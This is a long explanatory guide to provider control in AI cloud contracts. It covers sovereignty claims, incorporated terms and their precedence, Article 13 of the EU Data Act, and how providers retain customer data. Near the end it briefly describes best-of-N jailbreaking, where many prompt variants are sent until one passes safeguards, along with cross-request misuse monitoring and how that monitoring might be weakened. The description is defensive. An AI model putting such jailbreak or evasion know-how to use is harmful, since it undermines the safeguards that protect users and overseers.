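# Provider control in AI cloud contracts and what digital sovereignty claims mean

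## The parties to an AI cloud contract and the meanings of "digital sovereignty"

Under an AI cloud contract, an organisation pays to use an artificial intelligence model that runs on someone else's computers. The customer sends text or documents, the model returns an answer, and the customer pays by volume or against a sum agreed in advance. Insurers, hospitals and ministries buy AI this way, usually on terms that the seller drafted. Those terms determine who may keep the customer's data, what the customer may do with the model, when the service can stop and what leaving costs.

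In Europe the terms have also become a political matter, because most of the sellers are foreign. Three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which was still a proposal in mid-November 2026. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. Sellers have responded with "sovereign" offers, cloud or AI services that they market as giving the customer or its state control over data, operation or technology. How much control a customer gets depends on who the parties are and what the seller means by "sovereign".

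### From model developer to end user

The model developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Mistral, trains the model. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Running it on a customer's input to produce an output is called inference. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, runs the data centres where inference takes place. Some customers deal with neither company and buy from a reseller, which rents access to a model, builds it into a product such as a claims-handling tool, and sells that product. The customer is the organisation that signs the contract. Its end users are the employees or policyholders who type the questions, normally without having seen the terms.

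The provider is the company that sells access to the model under contract, whether that is the model developer or a cloud host. Customers generally have contractual rights only against the companies they contract with, but a company further up the supply chain may have the power to read their data or stop the service. UNCITRAL's *Notes on the Main Issues of Cloud Computing Contracts* (2019), a guide from the secretariat of the UN's trade-law commission, use the term "layered" for services whose seller is itself a customer of other sellers. The secretariat warned that a customer may not know which layers are in use at a given time, which makes the risks hard to identify.

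The layers are also not always independent of one another. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in an April 2026 filing, Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade. AWS also sells Anthropic's model, Claude, to its own business customers. A buyer that goes to AWS to depend less on Anthropic is therefore still contracting with a company that has close financial ties to Anthropic.

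### Three ways to buy a model

A customer that buys directly signs a contract with the model developer and sends requests to the developer's API, the interface through which one program calls another. The developer is responsible for inference and receives the customer content, meaning the customer's inputs and the outputs it gets back. The developer also enforces a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that the contract incorporates by reference. Some customers obtain zero data retention, a contractual promise not to store inputs or outputs after returning the answer.

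Customers who buy a model through a cloud host's marketplace pay for it on their existing cloud bill, which can obscure who runs the model and handles their data. For example, AWS customers can buy Claude in two forms. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs inference and is the only data processor, the legal term for a company that handles personal data on another's behalf. On the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs inference on infrastructure it manages, and AWS handles login and billing. In *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic argues for its own version by saying that customers get all of Claude's native features from day one.

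Those features come with different contractual commitments. Customers of the Claude Platform on AWS accept that Anthropic will process their data outside AWS "in a location of Anthropic's choosing", and AWS recommends Bedrock to anyone with strict residency requirements. AWS also leaves the Anthropic-run product out of its own certifications and audit reports, so a buyer that had relied on those audits would have to repeat its checks. According to AWS, the AWS Service Terms govern the product, and Anthropic's commercial terms, data processing addendum and usage policy also apply. If these documents conflict, the order of precedence determines which one prevails. Bedrock customers may also have a contract with the developer. Under an older version of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, a customer entered into an agreement with Anthropic simply by using the service, although AWS hosted and managed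 it.

The remaining way is for the customer to run the model on its own machines. This requires an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the customer can download and run. S&P Global lists Meta's Llama and the models of the French company Mistral among the alternatives to rented access. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so a Claude customer that wants this kind of control has to switch to a different model as well as a different contract. With a model run this way, no outside company needs to see the customer content, and no provider can switch the model off.

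The customer also takes over the work of running the model. Small language models run on ordinary computers but large ones need powerful servers, according to the European Parliament research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), and a company that does without the cloud bears the cost of that equipment and loses flexibility. *Deconstructing and achieving digital sovereignty for Europe* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, lists patching, maintenance and awkward licence terms as burdens of open-source software generally. Many organisations will compromise by running open-weight models on rented servers, which removes the model developer's control over the service but leaves the cloud host's in place.

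### Location, jurisdiction, operation and exit

Most definitions of digital sovereignty concern states. The EU's Joint Research Centre, which the Parliament's briefing quotes, defines the EU's version as the capacity "to exercise strategic independence in the digital domain" while remaining open to global networks. Singh and Sengupta, whose framework appears in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), divide sovereign AI into data, compute, models and norms. These definitions may help a ministry plan, but they give little help to a buyer assessing a contract. Governments seldom define the term in their digital strategies, according to the *Digital Sovereignty Control Framework for Military AI-based Cyber Security* (2025), and Clifford Chance calls it "widely used but not well defined". The term usually covers four distinct claims, about where the data is stored (location),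 whose law binds the provider (jurisdiction), who operates and updates the system (operation), and whether the customer can leave or continue without the provider (exit).

Location is the easiest kind of sovereignty to promise. Contracts do this through data residency, a commitment to store data, and sometimes to process it, in a named place. American cloud hosts use "sovereignty" in this sense when they promise to keep European data in Europe, as do governments, including India's, that push for domestic data centres. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy, and level 1 is mostly about location. It requires the provider to have its establishment and infrastructure in the EU and to keep customer data there, including telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to whoever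 runs it. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), put about 70% of public-sector activities at that level, so for most of the public sector "sovereign" could come to mean little more than located in Europe.

Jurisdiction is a separate matter because a company must obey the law of every country that has authority over it, wherever its servers are. A disclosure order requires a provider to hand over customer data, and the US CLOUD Act is the law Europeans cite most often in this context. A cut-off order, based on sanctions or export controls, requires a provider to stop serving someone. European officials had a live case in June 2026, when two Claude models were shut down nine days after the Commission presented its proposal. Mondaq called the coincidence instructive. *Sovereign 2.0* (Stark and Wilkie, 2026) describes how SecNumCloud, the trusted-cloud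 label from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, aims in part to shield sensitive data from foreign laws with cross-border reach. Canada's government has long made the same distinction between residency and sovereignty.

A server in Germany that a US company administers can be subject to US legal process, according to S&P Global. A customer that rents it gets the location it wanted but not the jurisdiction. Clifford Chance points out that a European company with American operations can also receive a CLOUD Act order, so a European head office does not rule out US jurisdiction.

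Technical measures can narrow the gap. Customer-held encryption keys stay outside the provider's control, so stored data is unreadable without the customer. They protect data less during inference, because an ordinary model has to work on readable text. Confidential computing protects data during this step with hardware that keeps it encrypted in memory and proves which software is running. S&P Global considers confidential computing the more complete solution but notes that it adds complexity and is not available everywhere.

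Engineers and security researchers prefer to define digital sovereignty as control over operations. In *Sovereign 2.0*, Stark and Wilkie argue for this sense by asking who can administer a service, approve changes, inspect the logs and command a recovery. They treat location as only a starting point. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly separates legal sovereignty, a matter of jurisdiction and formal ownership, from the practical ability to observe a system and act on it. Much of this practical power lies in the control plane, the software that allocates computing resources and enforces policies. In a large public cloud, the provider runs the control plane. Control over updates matters too, because a company that can change software remotely can also degrade it. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), level 4 of the Commission's proposal would require a provider to show that nobody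 in a third country effectively controls how its software components are developed or who maintains them.

Exit covers both moving to another supplier and carrying on without the present one. Moving is hard because of lock-in, the expense and other obstacles that keep a customer with a provider it would otherwise leave. UNCITRAL counts effort, time and relationships among these as well as money. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, which grew out of a tender for the EU institutions' own cloud, includes criteria for both the ease of migrating to other EU-controlled services and the ability to keep operating securely after a vendor withdraws support. Even so, a service at the minimum level for that tender could lose its security patches if the link to the underlying foreign technology broke. It would continue to run but become less safe over time.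 Private companies care about exit at least as much as governments do, but in Clifford Chance's experience they tend to speak of "resilience".

A strict promise on data location can make exit harder. In 2026, drone strikes damaged AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and impaired two of the company's zones in the Emirates. An affected customer that must keep its data in the country may not be allowed to use working capacity abroad.

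The distinction between the four claims also explains much of the dispute between the Commission and the providers' defenders. The Commission objects that the "sovereign" versions on sale do not resolve the reach of foreign law or the possibility of disruption, which concern jurisdiction and exit. Clifford Chance replies that sovereignty is a spectrum, and that customers can add contractual, physical and technical controls according to risk. Many of the controls it lists, such as European data centres and support staff, concern location and operation. Others do address the Commission's objections, including promises to fight government orders in court and Microsoft's arrangement with a European partner, Delos Cloud, to keep services running under sanctions. A promise to fight an order is useful, but the provider may lose. The Commission concedes that the top level of its framework, which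 requires no critical dependence on suppliers outside the EU, is out of reach for now because Europe relies on foreign chips and hardware, so anyone selling "full" sovereignty today is offering more than it thinks the market can supply.

### Four questions and an invented insurer

A buyer or auditor can check a sovereignty claim by breaking it down into powers over the customer: to read its data, move that data elsewhere, change the model, stop the service, and charge for leaving. For each power, they need to establish who holds it, which clause or law grants it, how much notice is due, and what data, money or working service the customer can recover afterwards.

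Buyers most easily neglect the terms on notice and recovery. UNCITRAL suggests that a contract may set stricter notice rules for one-sided termination and for suspension (a temporary stop to service that leaves the contract in force) than for routine messages. It also advises the parties to agree at the outset which data the customer may take away, who controls the decryption keys and how long an exit will take.

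The power to choose where Claude runs is a convenient test case. On the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic holds that power, and the customer grants it by using the service. The clause offers no remedy and sets no notice period for changing the location, so the customer would have to look for a notice period in Anthropic's data processing addendum. In practice, the remedy is to move to Bedrock, where AWS runs the same family of models and the answers to all four questions change.

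A hypothetical European insurer has signed a three-year contract with a minimum commitment of €3.6 million, or €1.2 million a year, which it must spend over the term whether or not it uses the service. It stores 40 terabytes of documents with the provider, along with a fine-tuned model, meaning one that has been trained further on the insurer's own examples. If the insurer left after the first year, having spent €1.2 million, it would still owe €2.4 million unless a clause released it. Whether it would owe the same sum if the provider cut it off depends on clauses that may be in any of several documents.

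## Finding every document that binds the customer and which one prevails

The insurer in the example signs a short order form, but AI contracts rely on incorporation by reference, in which the signed document names other documents, usually by web link, and makes them part of the agreement. The insurer needs all of these documents to tell who may read its claims files, or whether it would still owe €2.4 million after a cut-off.

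### Collecting the documents

The buyer starts with whatever it signed or clicked to accept and follows every reference to another document until no new ones turn up. It should save a dated copy of each document at signing, because a link normally leads to the current version. It should also note which company it is contracting with. European customers of Anthropic contract with its Irish subsidiary under Irish law, and OpenAI (2025) names OpenAI Ireland as the party to its data processing addendum for most European customers.

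Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* show how quickly the pile grows. They incorporate a usage policy, a supported-regions policy, a data processing addendum and a set of service-specific terms, and they make the pricing page part of the agreement. Customers who prepay also accept separate terms for credits. Most providers use some version of the same set:

| Document | What it settles | What to check |
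|---|---|---|
| Order form | Length of contract, quantities, price, minimum commitment | Whether it overrides the linked documents |
| Master agreement | Liability, suspension, termination, disputes | Which dated version applies |
| Service-specific terms | Exceptions for particular products | Whether a product in use has weaker protection, as beta services often do |
| Usage policy | Forbidden uses | Whether a breach allows suspension |
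| Supported-regions policy | Countries where customers may use the service | Branches and contractors abroad |
| Data processing addendum | Handling of personal data | Transfers outside the EU |
| Pricing page | Published rates | How soon an increase applies |

Some of these documents refer to further terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November 2026, link to separate terms for developers' apps, websites built with ChatGPT, financial data and credit scores, among other products. If the insurer's analysts start using the financial plugins, the insurer becomes bound by the Financial Services Terms and any restrictions from the businesses that supply the data. Its legal department may never hear about the change, so it makes sense to limit who can switch on new features.

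### Which document wins

Some of these documents will conflict, so the buyer has to find the order of precedence. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement puts the order form first, followed by the service-specific terms, the agreement itself and OpenAI's policies. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, records a newer version in force since 1 January 2026. The newer version probably keeps the same order, since OpenAI kept it in the agreement approved in April 2026 by the US General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency.

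OpenAI's Service Terms also provide that they control if they conflict with the customer's "Agreement". That word could be read to include the order form, which would put the Service Terms above the order form instead of below it. An insurer that has won a concession in its order form should add a sentence placing the form above the Service Terms by name.

AWS (2026) ranks its Customer Agreement above its policies but below its Service Terms. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* likewise take precedence over the Commercial Terms for the services they cover. All three companies therefore let product-level terms override the master agreement. This is reasonable because a general contract cannot anticipate how each product works, but it means a web page can override a clause that the customer's lawyers negotiated in the master agreement. Anthropic's clause on "Covered Models", for example, overrides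 even a promise of zero data retention. Lifshitz warns in *Beyond the Fine Print*, an article for business lawyers, that some vendors use separate, hyperlinked AI terms that contradict the main agreement and disclaim responsibility for the AI part of the service.

Anthropic's Commercial Terms do not rank the remaining documents against each other. If the usage policy conflicts with the data processing addendum, for example, the customer has to look in those documents for a rule on which prevails, and otherwise argue from general principles of interpretation. Many legal systems recognise the principle that an ambiguous clause is read against the party that drafted it, but Anthropic's terms exclude it by treating neither party as the drafter.

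### Buying the same model through a marketplace

A marketplace purchase adds a second set of documents, and the counterparty can differ from model to model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists the seller of each model. Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock, so its commercial terms (version dated 18 August 2025) apply on top of the AWS Customer Agreement and Service Terms. AWS itself sells the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops, and attaches the licence published with each model.

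Each company ranks its own documents, and neither ranks them against the other's. Anthropic requires marketplace customers to comply with the marketplace's policies and takes no responsibility for the marketplace itself. If the companies' rules for the customer differ, the safe course is to follow the stricter one. To establish what it is owed, the customer has to work out which company made the promise.

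Tracking versions is also harder. AWS publishes a dated copy of Anthropic's terms, but those terms let Anthropic update them by posting a new version, so the insurer would need to watch both companies' sites. Some AWS promises are weaker for a model that AWS did not make. AWS normally gives 12 months' notice before it drops a material functionality that a customer is using, but it can terminate immediately if its relationship ends with a partner whose technology it uses.

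Customers of a reseller also have to trace the terms set by its suppliers. The *Additional AI Terms* (2026) of Hyland, a business-software vendor, link to the AWS Service Terms and the model developers' terms and apply both to the AI models Hyland obtains through Bedrock. An insurer that bought a claims-handling tool on such terms could be bound by the rules of a model developer its purchasing team had never dealt with.

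### When the provider changes the terms

AWS can change its Customer Agreement by posting a new version, which takes effect immediately unless AWS emails a different date. Continued use counts as consent, and the customer is responsible for checking the site. AWS commits to longer notice of some changes, including 30 days for a price increase and 90 days for an adverse change to a service level agreement, which promises a certain uptime. It also gives 30 days' notice of materially adverse changes to customers whose contracts Australian competition law defines as consumer or small-business contracts, which suggests that AWS can give advance notice when it has a legal reason to.

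Anthropic's changes take effect 30 days after it posts them, except that changes it makes in response to law or regulation apply at once. Its changes do not apply retroactively. Anthropic offers email alerts for updates to five documents, but not for the pricing page or the credit terms, so customers have to check those two themselves.

OpenAI gives more protection to customers with a signed order form. Under the May 2025 text, it gives at least 30 days' notice of updates that it judges to be material, and other updates apply as soon as it posts them. Updates do not apply to an order form that both sides signed before OpenAI announced the change, unless the law requires it. Orders placed on an automated web page lack this exemption. For OpenAI's policies, including the Service Terms, the version in force at the customer's latest order or renewal continues to apply. The terms for a new service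 are those current when the customer first uses it.

Suppose the insurer signed an OpenAI order form in March 2026 under these rules. The Service Terms in force that month would bind it, and the November version would apply only after the insurer renewed, placed a new order or used a newly added service. An auditor who downloaded the November version could be checking the wrong document. Buying extra licences through a new order form could also replace the March version with a later one, so the insurer should compare the two before it orders.

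Under Google's standard cloud terms in 2025, material changes took effect 30 days after posting, or immediately if they concerned new functionality or changes in law. The terms ranked the data processing addendum above the rest of the agreement and other linked terms last, so a product page could not override a data commitment. Microsoft's data protection addendum in 2025, by contrast, fixed its terms for the length of a subscription, except for new features. Both companies revise these texts regularly, so a buyer should check the version it is about to accept.

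A customer that objects to a change can usually leave. AWS and Anthropic both let customers terminate at any time for any reason. Leaving could be expensive for the insurer because of its minimum commitment.

### Why a press release seldom binds the provider

Much of what buyers believe about "sovereign" AI comes from announcements and sales presentations. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, a guide for cloud and AI customers by the US law firm Baker Donelson, warns that commitments in press releases, blog posts and sales materials are not enforceable. Courts generally treat such statements as publicity because they address the whole market and are rarely specific enough to be a promise to one customer.

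An integration clause, also called an entire-agreement clause, makes the written documents the whole contract, so even a specific promise made earlier can lose its force at signing. Anthropic's terms supersede all other understandings about the services. OpenAI's clause covers earlier written and oral communications, and ConductAtlas' *Agreement supersedes all prior agreements* (2026) confirms that the clause is in the terms effective from January 2026.

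AWS's clause goes further by excluding earlier representations and, specifically, terms related to responses to a request for proposal or other questionnaire. Regulated companies often use such questionnaires to choose a supplier. If the insurer relied on AWS's answer about where its support engineers were based, the standard agreement would give it no contractual right to hold AWS to that answer. The clause does, however, preserve the customer's prior commitments to purchase services.

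Integration clauses generally do not protect a company that lied to win the contract, and in some legal systems a customer may also have a claim for a careless false statement. Those claims are slow and hard to prove. It is easier for the customer to attach the questionnaire answers to the order form, state that they are contractual commitments, and rank them above the linked terms. The customer can also copy the sentence that matters from a press release into the order form. If the provider refuses to include it, that is a reason to give the statement less weight.

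### What large customers can negotiate

The version of OpenAI's agreement that the General Services Administration approved shows what a very large buyer can get. Material updates take effect only when both parties sign them. The policies are attached to the contract as well as linked. OpenAI may not materially reduce the services without the government's express consent, and a suspension for breaking the rules is subject to the government's disputes procedure. An earlier government contract with OpenAI froze the policies at its effective date, and later material updates applied only if the customer agreed.

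The US government obtained some of these terms because, according to the addendum, some of OpenAI's ordinary terms were inconsistent with procurement law. An insurer cannot use that argument. Even the government's version defines the service-specific terms as those attached to the contract "and" those on OpenAI's website, so the parties could still disagree about which copy governs after a small change online. New services also come with the policies in force when the customer first uses them.

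Smaller customers mostly get the standard terms, which still give them some rights. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes a clause in the January 2026 text that lets a customer terminate with thirty days' written notice after a material reduction in the service. The customer must choose to do so within five business days of hearing from OpenAI, so the clause is of little use to a company that leaves contract notices unread or cannot assess the effect of a change within a week.

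A mid-sized buyer like the insurer has some room to negotiate, especially when it is committing €3.6 million. It should first ask for a sentence that puts the order form above every linked document, since all its other concessions depend on that. It should then ask to fix the versions of the linked terms for three years, except for changes the law requires. It should also ask for a right to terminate without paying the remaining commitment if a change harms it. Providers can reasonably object to freezing every document, because they need to ban new kinds of misuse quickly and cannot run a different usage policy for each customer. The termination right meets that objection, since the provider keeps its uniform policy and the customer does not have to pay for a service it can no longer use.

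### What Article 13 of the EU Data Act can strike out

European customers that fail to negotiate better terms have a limited legal remedy under the Data Act, an EU regulation on data access and use, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025. Under Article 13, an unfair term that one business unilaterally imposes on another does not bind the second business. The article covers terms about data access and use, and about liability and remedies for breaching or ending data-related obligations. A term is unfair if its use grossly deviates from good commercial practice in data access and use, contrary to good faith and fair dealing.

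Article 13 also lists terms that are always unfair, including those that exclude or limit the imposing party's liability for intentional acts or gross negligence and those that give it the exclusive right to interpret the contract. Other listed terms are presumed unfair, though the provider can try to justify them. These include terms that let the provider use the customer's data in a way that seriously harms the customer's legitimate interests, stop the customer from obtaining a copy of its data within a reasonable period after termination, or let the provider terminate at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds.

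AWS's liability limits for customers in the EU don't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. AWS doesn't explain this exemption, but it closely matches the first group. Anthropic's liability cap has no such exemption and applies "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law", so a European customer may have to rely on the statute to get the same result.

The presumption on unilateral changes covers only substantial changes to the price or to the nature, format, quality or quantity of the data to be shared, and only where the contract specifies neither a valid reason nor a right to terminate. In a contract of indefinite length, a provider can keep a power to change terms if the contract states a valid reason, requires reasonable notice and lets the customer leave at no cost. A right to change terms just by posting them, with no stated reason or notice, does not meet those conditions.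 But a provider can answer that its customers may terminate at any time, and a change to a usage policy may fall outside the article because it does not concern data.

A customer must also have tried to negotiate, not just clicked "I accept", because a term counts as unilaterally imposed only if one party supplied it and the other tried and failed to influence its content. The provider has the burden of proving that it did not impose the term, but the customer needs some evidence that it asked for changes, so the insurer should make its requests in writing and keep the refusal. A partial success can weaken its position later, because a term that the two sides negotiated and amended is no longer unilaterally imposed.

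Article 13 does not apply to the main subject matter of the contract or to whether the price is adequate. It removes an unfair term and, where the term can be separated, leaves the rest of the contract in force, so it will not supply the exit plan or notice period that the insurer failed to get. The parties cannot agree to exclude it. For contracts concluded on or before 12 September 2025, it applies only from 12 September 2027, and then only if they are of indefinite duration or run until at least January 2034. A customer enforcing the article against Anthropic would normally have to attempt settlement for 45 days and then go before a sole arbitrator in Dublin, and the disputed clause could stay in use in the meantime.

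## What the provider may keep, read and use

Suppose one of the insurer's claims handlers pastes a policyholder's medical report into a tool built on Claude and asks for a summary. Anthropic may keep a copy of the report long after the tool has answered. A different clause governs what Anthropic may do with the text at each stage, and some important limits appear only on help pages.

### From submission to deletion

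Anthropic agrees in its Commercial Terms that the customer keeps all rights to its inputs and owns the outputs. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement has the same arrangement. Ownership does little to limit storage, because a provider can keep a copy of the customer's text for as long as the contract allows.

Both companies promise not to train on business content unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's promise covers training models, while OpenAI's covers any use of the content "to develop or improve the Services". At Anthropic, turning on one setting, "Development Partner Mode", permits the company to train on whatever the customer submits, so the insurer should restrict who can change that setting.

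The contract is vaguer about storage. The schedule to Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) limits storage of personal data to the term of the agreement, which for the insurer would be three years. Most customers have a shorter period in mind, because Anthropic promises on a help page, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days. A newer developer page, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, states that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain models. The two pages are hard to reconcile, so a customer without a signed promise should assume 30 days. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if keeping them is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

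During that time, automated classifiers check the text for misuse. If they flag an exchange as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. An insurer's files often mention overdoses, arson and assault, so the classifiers may well flag some innocent exchanges.

If the insurer sends 10,000 prompts a day, Anthropic holds about 300,000 exchanges at any moment under a 30-day retention period. If the classifiers flag one in a thousand, about 7,300 flagged exchanges would build up over two years.

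People may then read flagged material. Anthropic's confidentiality clause limits access to employees, agents and advisers who need to know, but its standard terms do not require it to tell the customer when someone has looked at the material. The addendum also describes this customer's data incorrectly. It lists "special categories" of personal data, a term in EU data protection law that includes health data, as "None". OpenAI's equivalent schedule treats any sensitive data as unexpected. An insurer that sends medical reports every day should have the schedule corrected before it signs.

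Subcontractors may handle the text too. Anthropic must give reasonable notice of a new one that will have access to personal data, and a customer that does not object within 15 days is deemed to consent. If the customer objects, both sides must seek a solution in good faith. OpenAI gives customers 30 days to object, and if the dispute is not resolved, either side may end the affected service, with a refund of prepaid fees for the remaining period. Both companies accept responsibility for their subcontractors' failures, up to the liability limits in the main agreement.

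Usage records follow different rules from the text. OpenAI's data residency promise excludes "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics, support requests and the schemas customers write to make the model answer in a fixed format. A schema with a field called "suspected_fraud_reason" could therefore leave the region even if the claim did not. A support request could reveal far more if an employee pasted part of a claim into it.

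If the claims handler sends feedback by clicking the thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. Its terms also let it use feedback without obligation to the customer, and they do not make clear whether the ban on training covers a conversation attached to the feedback. The insurer can avoid this by removing the button from its tool.

When the contract ends, Anthropic has 30 days to delete the customer's data, and the customer can ask for a copy during that time. Anthropic may keep data that the law requires it to store, that it needs to resolve a dispute, or that is "necessary to combat harmful use of the Services". The last exception has no time limit. OpenAI also promises deletion within 30 days, with a similar exception for abusive content.

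Anthropic's confidentiality duties continue after termination. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement does not list confidentiality among the clauses that survive termination, so a customer should check the current list and add confidentiality if it is still missing.

### Six providers' business terms compared

The table shows what generally applies to business customers. The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS are based on their autumn 2026 documentation. Those for Microsoft, Google and Mistral are based on terms and documentation from 2025, so a buyer should check them against the current text.

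| Provider | Trains on business content? | Default storage | Who may read it | How to avoid storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, direct | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years | Approved reviewers, mainly for flagged content | Zero data retention, by approval |
| OpenAI, API | Only if the customer opts in | Abuse logs up to 30 days; some features until deletion | Authorised reviewers investigating abuse | Zero data retention, by approval |
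| Microsoft, OpenAI models on Azure | Only with permission | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring | Microsoft staff, based in the European Economic Area for deployments there | Modified abuse monitoring, by approval |
| Google, Gemini on Vertex AI | Only with permission | Cache of up to 24 hours; may log suspicious prompts | Google staff investigating abuse | Turn off caching; customers billed by invoice are exempt from abuse logging |
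| AWS, Bedrock | No | None for older Claude models; up to 30 days for some newer models | AWS staff, if the model developer requires review | Already the default for many models |
| Mistral, API | Not on paid plans | 30 days for abuse monitoring | Mistral staff investigating abuse | Zero data retention, on request |

The same model can fall under different rows of the table. Anthropic is the data processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace for models, so a customer that buys Claude there needs to read Anthropic's retention rules as well as Microsoft's.

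Consumer accounts have weaker terms. Anthropic may keep consumers' chats in de-identified form for up to five years if they let it use the chats to improve Claude. OpenAI has trained on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, and Mistral has done the same with the free version of its chatbot. A claims handler who uses a personal account to get around a slow company tool therefore puts the policyholder's report under terms the insurer never accepted.

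### What zero data retention leaves out

Anthropic's zero data retention promise covers storage "at rest", meaning on disk or similar, and the company enables it separately for each organisation. If the insurer opens a second account for a subsidiary, that account has ordinary storage until Anthropic enables zero data retention for it too.

The promise also doesn't cover features that need to store data. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which process many requests together, for 29 days. It keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire, and data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days. Its API does not block these features for a customer with zero data retention. If an engineer moved the insurer's nightly claims run to the batch service, the promise would no longer cover that data, and the engineer would not see an error.

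OpenAI's zero data retention setting has similar gaps. It turns off the option to store responses, but it doesn't cover files, batch jobs or document indexes. The insurer's 40 terabytes of stored documents fall outside it almost by definition.

AWS offers better technical enforcement. An administrator can set a Bedrock account to a mode called "none", and AWS then rejects any request to a model that requires storage. The insurer can also apply a policy that stops staff from choosing another mode. The setting covers only one AWS region, so an administrator has to repeat it in each region the insurer uses.

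Some exceptions apply whatever the customer arranges. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Because a small amount of data may still be kept, the insurer should avoid telling its policyholders that no copy can ever exist.

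### How Anthropic overrode the promise for Covered Models

The most important limit on zero data retention is the provider's power to withdraw it for a particular model. Anthropic's Service Specific Terms let the company designate a model as a "Covered Model". For such a model, the customer agrees that Anthropic may retain the customer's inputs, outputs and other usage data and review them for safety. The clause expressly supersedes zero data retention and supplements the data processing addendum. It also applies when the customer uses the model through a cloud host, and Anthropic then processes the data under its own addendum or another data processing agreement with the customer.

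The clause contains no test for designation, no notice period and no maximum storage time. Anthropic's support page *Covered Models* describes designated models as a substantial step up in capability that creates elevated risk if people misuse them, and it sets a minimum retention period of 30 days. Anthropic can edit this page more easily than a signed contract. So far it has designated six models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The clause does not prevent Anthropic from designating a model that customers already use.

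On Bedrock, inference data from earlier Claude models stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). To use Fable 5, which launched in June, a customer had to select a mode called "provider_data_share", which allowed AWS to send prompts and outputs to Anthropic for human review and 30 days of storage. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that AWS had given up its neutral position between customer and developer. Customers that had chosen Bedrock to keep their data from Anthropic could stay on older models or give up that protection.

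Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one gets past the model's safeguards. Each request may look harmless or fail, so a system that discards each one after checking it would miss the pattern. Anthropic also wanted to detect espionage and data extortion campaigns.

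Anthropic later explained in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some misuse involved credentials stolen from businesses, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time. An honest customer, such as a bank, could therefore have a thief using its account.

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can do so, through a controlled process, and each access leaves a record that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the stored data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the data or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. These are serious protections, but they come from a privacy page, and the clause does not mention them.

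Many customers still could not accept the arrangement. Banks, hospitals and law firms have rules about who may see confidential material, and Anthropic's reviewers are outsiders. If Anthropic holds their data, they may also have to notify every client and amend contracts. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Microsoft restricted its own internal use of the models.

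Willing's claim that the storage violates the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is too broad. The GDPR allows a processor to store personal data if the customer has a lawful basis and can show that the storage is necessary. The insurer would have to make that case for medical reports, and its supplier's newest model requiring storage is a weak justification when an older model could write the same summary.

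Competition probably helped customers. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI announced it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models and previewed Private Safety Processing. This system looks for patterns across requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff receive only a narrow signal about the type of risk. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented OpenAI and Anthropic as opposites.

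OpenAI reserves the right in its documentation to make models ineligible for zero data retention for specific customers, after notifying them in writing. Under one option, it stores their content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires review. Under the other, it may store and read content that its classifiers flag, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. These terms are better for the customer than Anthropic's clause because they apply customer by customer and require advance notice, but OpenAI can still override its promise of zero data retention.

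Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic changed its approach with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems still scan a rolling window of traffic, but the alerts go to the customer's staff, and Anthropic's employees do not have to review anything. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and does not charge for it, although the cloud host bills for storage.

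Detecting attacks that span several requests requires someone to store those requests, but the new design suggests that it need not be the provider. This weakens the case for the June policy. However, a customer who is the attacker would receive alerts about itself, and attacks spread across several customers may be harder to detect when each holds its own logs. Anthropic can limit these risks by choosing which customers are eligible, so a mid-sized insurer may not qualify.

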